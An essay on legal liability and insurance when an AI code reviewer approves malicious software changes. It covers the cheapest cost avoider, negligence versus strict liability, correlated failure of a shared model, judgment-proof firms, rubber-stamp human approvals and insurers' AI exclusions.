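The cheapest-cost-avoider idea assumes, as Shavell notes, that either party could prevent the accident alone, so the law only has to choose the party that can do so at lower cost. AI code review is different because the vendor improves the reviewer and the deploying firm decides what the reviewer may approve. The table compares their precautions, using the assumed figures above and dividing the vendor's $1 million among its 1,000 customers.

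| Precautions | Yearly cost per customer | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| People check all 2,700 sensitive changes | $135,000 | $120,000 | $255,000 |
| Better AI reviewer | $1,000 | $180,000 | $181,000 |
| Better AI reviewer, and people check all 2,700 | $136,000 | $72,000 | $208,000 |
| Better AI reviewer, and people check the riskiest 900 | $46,000 | $93,600 | $139,600 |

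The vendor is the cheapest cost avoider, but the total cost is lowest when the vendor improves the AI reviewer and the firm checks the riskiest 900 of the 2,700 changes. Once the reviewer is better, checking all 2,700 costs more than it saves. Typical contracts give the vendor little reason to improve the reviewer, so a firm that bears its own losses pays engineers to make up for some of the reviewer's weaknesses.

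Under strict liability, dividing the loss between the AI vendor and the firm using its reviewer leaves both with too little incentive to take care. If each bears half the loss, each gains only half the benefit of its own precautions. Shavell shows that companies acting independently under this rule take the right care only if each faces the entire loss, which is impossible if their shares add up to 100%. Negligence can do better because a company that falls below its standard of care bears the whole loss if the other company meets its own. A court could expect the vendor to test its reviewer and the firm to have people check workflows and login code.

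The rules on proving causation can undermine that approach. Suppose the vendor carelessly fails to make the improvement, and ten customers suffer attacks. The improvement would have caught 40% of the missed changes, so each customer can show only a 40% chance that it would have prevented their loss. A court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities (more than 50%) rejects all ten claims, although four of the losses were avoidable. The firm that skipped human review could instead lose every case, including those in which review would have made no difference, because engineers would have caught 60% of the changes.

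Shavell describes an alternative, used by some courts, in which a defendant pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. The vendor would then owe 40% of each loss, or $120 million in total without a cap, which matches the benefit of the improvement. Software may allow a simpler solution. If the vendor has kept the old model and the exact change, an expert can run the improved reviewer on that change and see whether it raises a warning.

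Another weakness of negligence, which Shavell (1980) analysed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, is that courts consider how carefully a company carries out an activity but seldom how much of it the company does. A firm that reviews each approval properly pays nothing for the attacks that still get through, so it has too little reason to limit the kinds of change the AI may approve. Strict liability would make it pay for those attacks, but can also give victims less reason to protect themselves unless their own carelessness reduces their compensation. Dari Mattiacci and Parisi, in *The Economics of Tort Law*, conclude that no liability rule can give every party perfect incentives.

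### One model, a thousand failures

The calculations so far treat attacks on different customers as independent. If each of 1,000 customers has a 1% chance of a failure each year, the vendor expects ten failures a year and would practically never see more than 25, so both the vendor and an insurer can plan for them.

Suppose instead that attackers find one weakness in the model that all 1,000 customers share. If there is a 1% chance each year that every customer fails at once, the average is still ten failures a year, but they come a thousand at a time, decades apart. The customers would lose $30 billion. With liability capped at one year's fees, the vendor would owe $108 million, its entire annual revenue from these customers. With a cap of $5 million per customer, it would owe $5 billion and go bankrupt, so customers would still not recover most of their losses, and the vendor would not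 have much more reason to prevent a simultaneous failure.

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives a similar example from manufacturing. An AI vision system on a production line can pass a whole run of faulty goods before a person notices, resulting in thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identified dependence on a few underlying models as the clearest new problem for insurers. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb one very large AI loss but cannot readily price a model provider's mistake that affects many insured companies at once.

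Liability gives each deploying firm little reason to avoid the most popular model. If that model is also the best, choosing it is a sensible way for a firm to protect itself, but it adds one more victim to any shared failure. The vendor can reduce this danger by using several models or by letting a new model approve changes for a few customers first. Using several models helps less if the same malicious change deceives all of them, and customers can't judge how likely that is without test results.

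### Firms that cannot pay

A firm can't lose more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court judgment is worth little against a company with no money. In Shavell's model, a firm that spends x on care has probability p(x) of causing an accident with harm h. If its assets y are less than h, the firm minimises x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h, and so ignores any harm beyond its assets.

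If the invoicing firm had only $3 million, a $30 million loss would bankrupt it, and its customers would bear the other $27 million. Human review would then be worth only $18,000 a year to the firm, even under the strictest liability. A small firm that also makes fewer changes would still have reason to pay for review, because checking 300 sensitive changes would cost $15,000. The problem is more serious if a few developers use AI agents to produce as much code as a large company, or if a tiny firm holds data on millions of people.

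Such firms also buy too little insurance. A firm with $3 million that bought $30 million of cover would mostly be paying to protect other people, because without the cover it would simply go bankrupt. Shavell discusses three remedies, each with a drawback here:

- Lawmakers can make a richer company with some control over the risk liable too. The tool vendor is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't control the firm's passwords or merge rules.
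- They can require liability insurance. This improves care if insurers can observe precautions and price them, but otherwise it can make firms more careless.
- They can require a minimum level of assets, which would keep out small firms whose products are worth the risk.

### A person who signs without reading

A rule that rewards human approval may lead people to approve code they have not read. In the example, a real review of 2,700 changes costs $135,000 a year. If an engineer spends one minute on each and clicks "approve", the cost falls to $4,500, but the merge record still shows a human approval. If that record counts as proof of care in court, with a customer or under a safe harbour, the firm can get nearly all the legal benefit for about 3% of the cost.

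The engineer may then take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined accidents involving automated systems and found that public accounts focused on the nearest operators, who had limited knowledge or control, rather than on the automation. Elish compared the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator takes the damage and protects the technology's reputation.

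An engineer who approved a malicious change might damage their reputation or lose their job, but would rarely owe the wholesaler anything, because employers usually pay for their employees' mistakes. The vendor gains more from having a human approval on record. It already tells customers in its terms to check the output, and it can use the approval to argue that the customer did check and missed the attack too.

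Better evidence of real review would make this trick harder. A firm could record how long reviewers spend on sensitive changes and how often they reject one, and plant harmless test attacks among the real pull requests. If a reviewer approves 60 files in a minute and misses every planted attack, the approval is worthless as a precaution. Assigning fewer changes to each person would also help, since even a conscientious engineer can't read 100 changes in a morning.

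### What insurers do

Insurance can spread losses and still preserve the incentive to prevent them. Suppose the invoicing firm insures the full $30 million. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be $300,000 a year without human review and $120,000 with it. Spending $135,000 on review would save the firm $180,000 in premiums, so it would have the same incentive to review as if it were uninsured. If the insurer can't tell whether people read the code, it charges the same premium either way, and the firm saves money by skipping the review.

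Jeremiah Sahlberg of the security consultancy Tevora said in *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers have begun asking companies about their rules for using AI, their inventories of AI systems and how they evaluate the risks. Tevora sells help with these matters, so it benefits if companies take the questions seriously.

Firms' answers to insurers may be unreliable. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders, sponsored by the security company RSA. Of those extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organisation, 49% reported an incident involving an agent, compared with 17% of the least confident. Some firms may have become confident because they improved their controls after an incident, so the survey doesn't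 show that confidence causes carelessness. But an insurer that gave a discount for confident answers could easily reward the wrong firms. Merge settings and test results would be better evidence.

Some insurers are excluding AI instead. In January 2026 ISO, the part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard American insurance policies, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use these forms or their own versions by April. By mid-2026 a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. The number of affected customers is unknown, because an insurer can file an exclusion without putting it in every policy.

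The broadest ISO form excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons notes that the form's definition of generative AI includes systems that create text or code, and an AI reviewer fits that definition. If a malicious change stopped a patient's insulin pump, the pump maker's insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the reviewer's approval. The pump maker would reply that the injury arose out of an attacker's code, which the AI merely failed to stop. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly but interpret exclusions narrowly, so the pump maker could not be sure it was covered. The exclusion matters less to the wholesaler, because general liability policies seldom cover purely financial losses anyway.

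Cyber insurance matters more for most malicious changes. It commonly covers investigation, recovery, lost business and legal costs after a security breach. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI, rather than adding exclusions. The hardest cases involve AI agents that cause losses without any attacker or unauthorised access. An attacker who uses a stolen developer account is a conventional intruder, so an AI's approval of the change should not by itself remove the cover. But some insurers are discussing exclusions for a single model failure that hits many companies, which is the loss customers would find hardest to bear alone.

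A deploying firm may need several policies for one attack. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM named four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and a faulty output that harms someone else, and said each involves different policies. Hinton (2026) pointed out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that they did not say which policy would pay for which loss. In the $30 million example, a cyber policy might cover the $4 million of investigation and rebuilding, while compensation to business customers might fall under technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that a product or service failed. Neither policy is likely to pay for all the subscriptions the firm loses over the following years.

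New AI insurance policies cover some of the gaps. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Munich Re insures developers and users of AI against poor model performance, and that specialists such as Armilla and AIUC sell separate AI policies. A vendor could use such a policy to back a promise that its reviewer will catch a minimum share of planted attacks. But Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells evidence to insurers, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that the new policies are usually narrow and can have low coverage limits.

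Kenneally also examined 357 AI incidents and found that in 329 of them no standard cyber precaution, such as multi-factor sign-in or prompt security updates, would have helped. The share is probably lower for malicious software changes, because many AI incidents involve faulty output and no intruder, whereas multi-factor sign-in might stop an attack that begins with a stolen developer account. The figure still supports asking different questions about the AI reviewer itself, since checking a user's identity does not show whether an approval was sound.

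Experts disagree about where the AI insurance market is heading. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers are regulating AI by withdrawing from it instead of setting standards under which they would cover it. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect fears about insurability to prove exaggerated, because existing policies cover much AI liability and dedicated policies should grow as cyber insurance did. Their view seems more plausible for individual attacks through an AI reviewer, because insurers have long experience of hacking. It is less convincing for the failure of a model that many companies share, where that experience is of little use.

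An insurer can also refuse to pay because the customer misdescribed its security. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an American electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had wrongly said it protected its servers with multi-factor sign-in. The company agreed to the cancellation within weeks, so it had no cover for the attack.

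A firm that makes a false statement about human review can breach its contracts with customers, and it could also lose its insurance. If the statement was true when made but later became false, the policy's wording would determine whether the firm had to tell the insurer before renewal. English law treats honest but careless mistakes more leniently. In those cases, an insurer that would have charged twice the premium had it known the truth can pay half the claim. Refusing a claim penalizes the firm for its false statement, but if the firm then goes bankrupt, its customers bear the loss.

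### Whether liability changes security spending

The theory is much stronger than the evidence. Shavell describes the 2005 survey as mainly theoretical, and cautions that the threat of a lawsuit may hardly change how people drive, because drivers already fear being hurt. Liability may also have little effect on software firms, which already fear losing customers. If so, more liability would compensate more victims without making code much safer.

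Payment cards provide some of the best evidence that moving a loss can change behaviour. Until October 2015, American banks generally bore the cost when criminals used counterfeit cards in shops. The card networks then moved that cost to the shop if its terminal could not read a card's chip. By Visa's count, the number of merchant locations accepting chip cards grew from fewer than 400,000 just before the change to more than three million by the end of 2018. Other pressures contributed, since banks were issuing chip cards at the same time. It is also much easier to check whether a shop has a chip terminal than whether an AI reviewer is good.

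In the 1980s and early 1990s, American banks generally had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was at fault, while British banks could more easily blame the customer. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson found that British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who did not have to take complaints seriously became careless. The comparison covers only two countries, but it suggests that liability can lead a company to spend its security budget more effectively without spending more.

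Romanosky and two colleagues estimated in 2011 that American laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Those laws also let victims protect themselves, for example by closing an account, so the study can't show how much of the reduction came from better security.

Liability also has costs that might outweigh a small improvement. Shavell cites estimates that the American system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, courts and the parties' time for every dollar victims receive. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Geistfeld warns that making companies strictly liable for AI injuries could raise the cost of insurance so much that it harms the people the rule is meant to protect.

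Europe may soon provide better evidence, because the new product liability rules are taking effect in some member states before others. Researchers could compare how often firms in Germany and Austria require a person to approve sensitive changes. The difference may be small even if liability makes firms more careful, since a firm that sells the same app in both countries has little reason to review its code differently for each.
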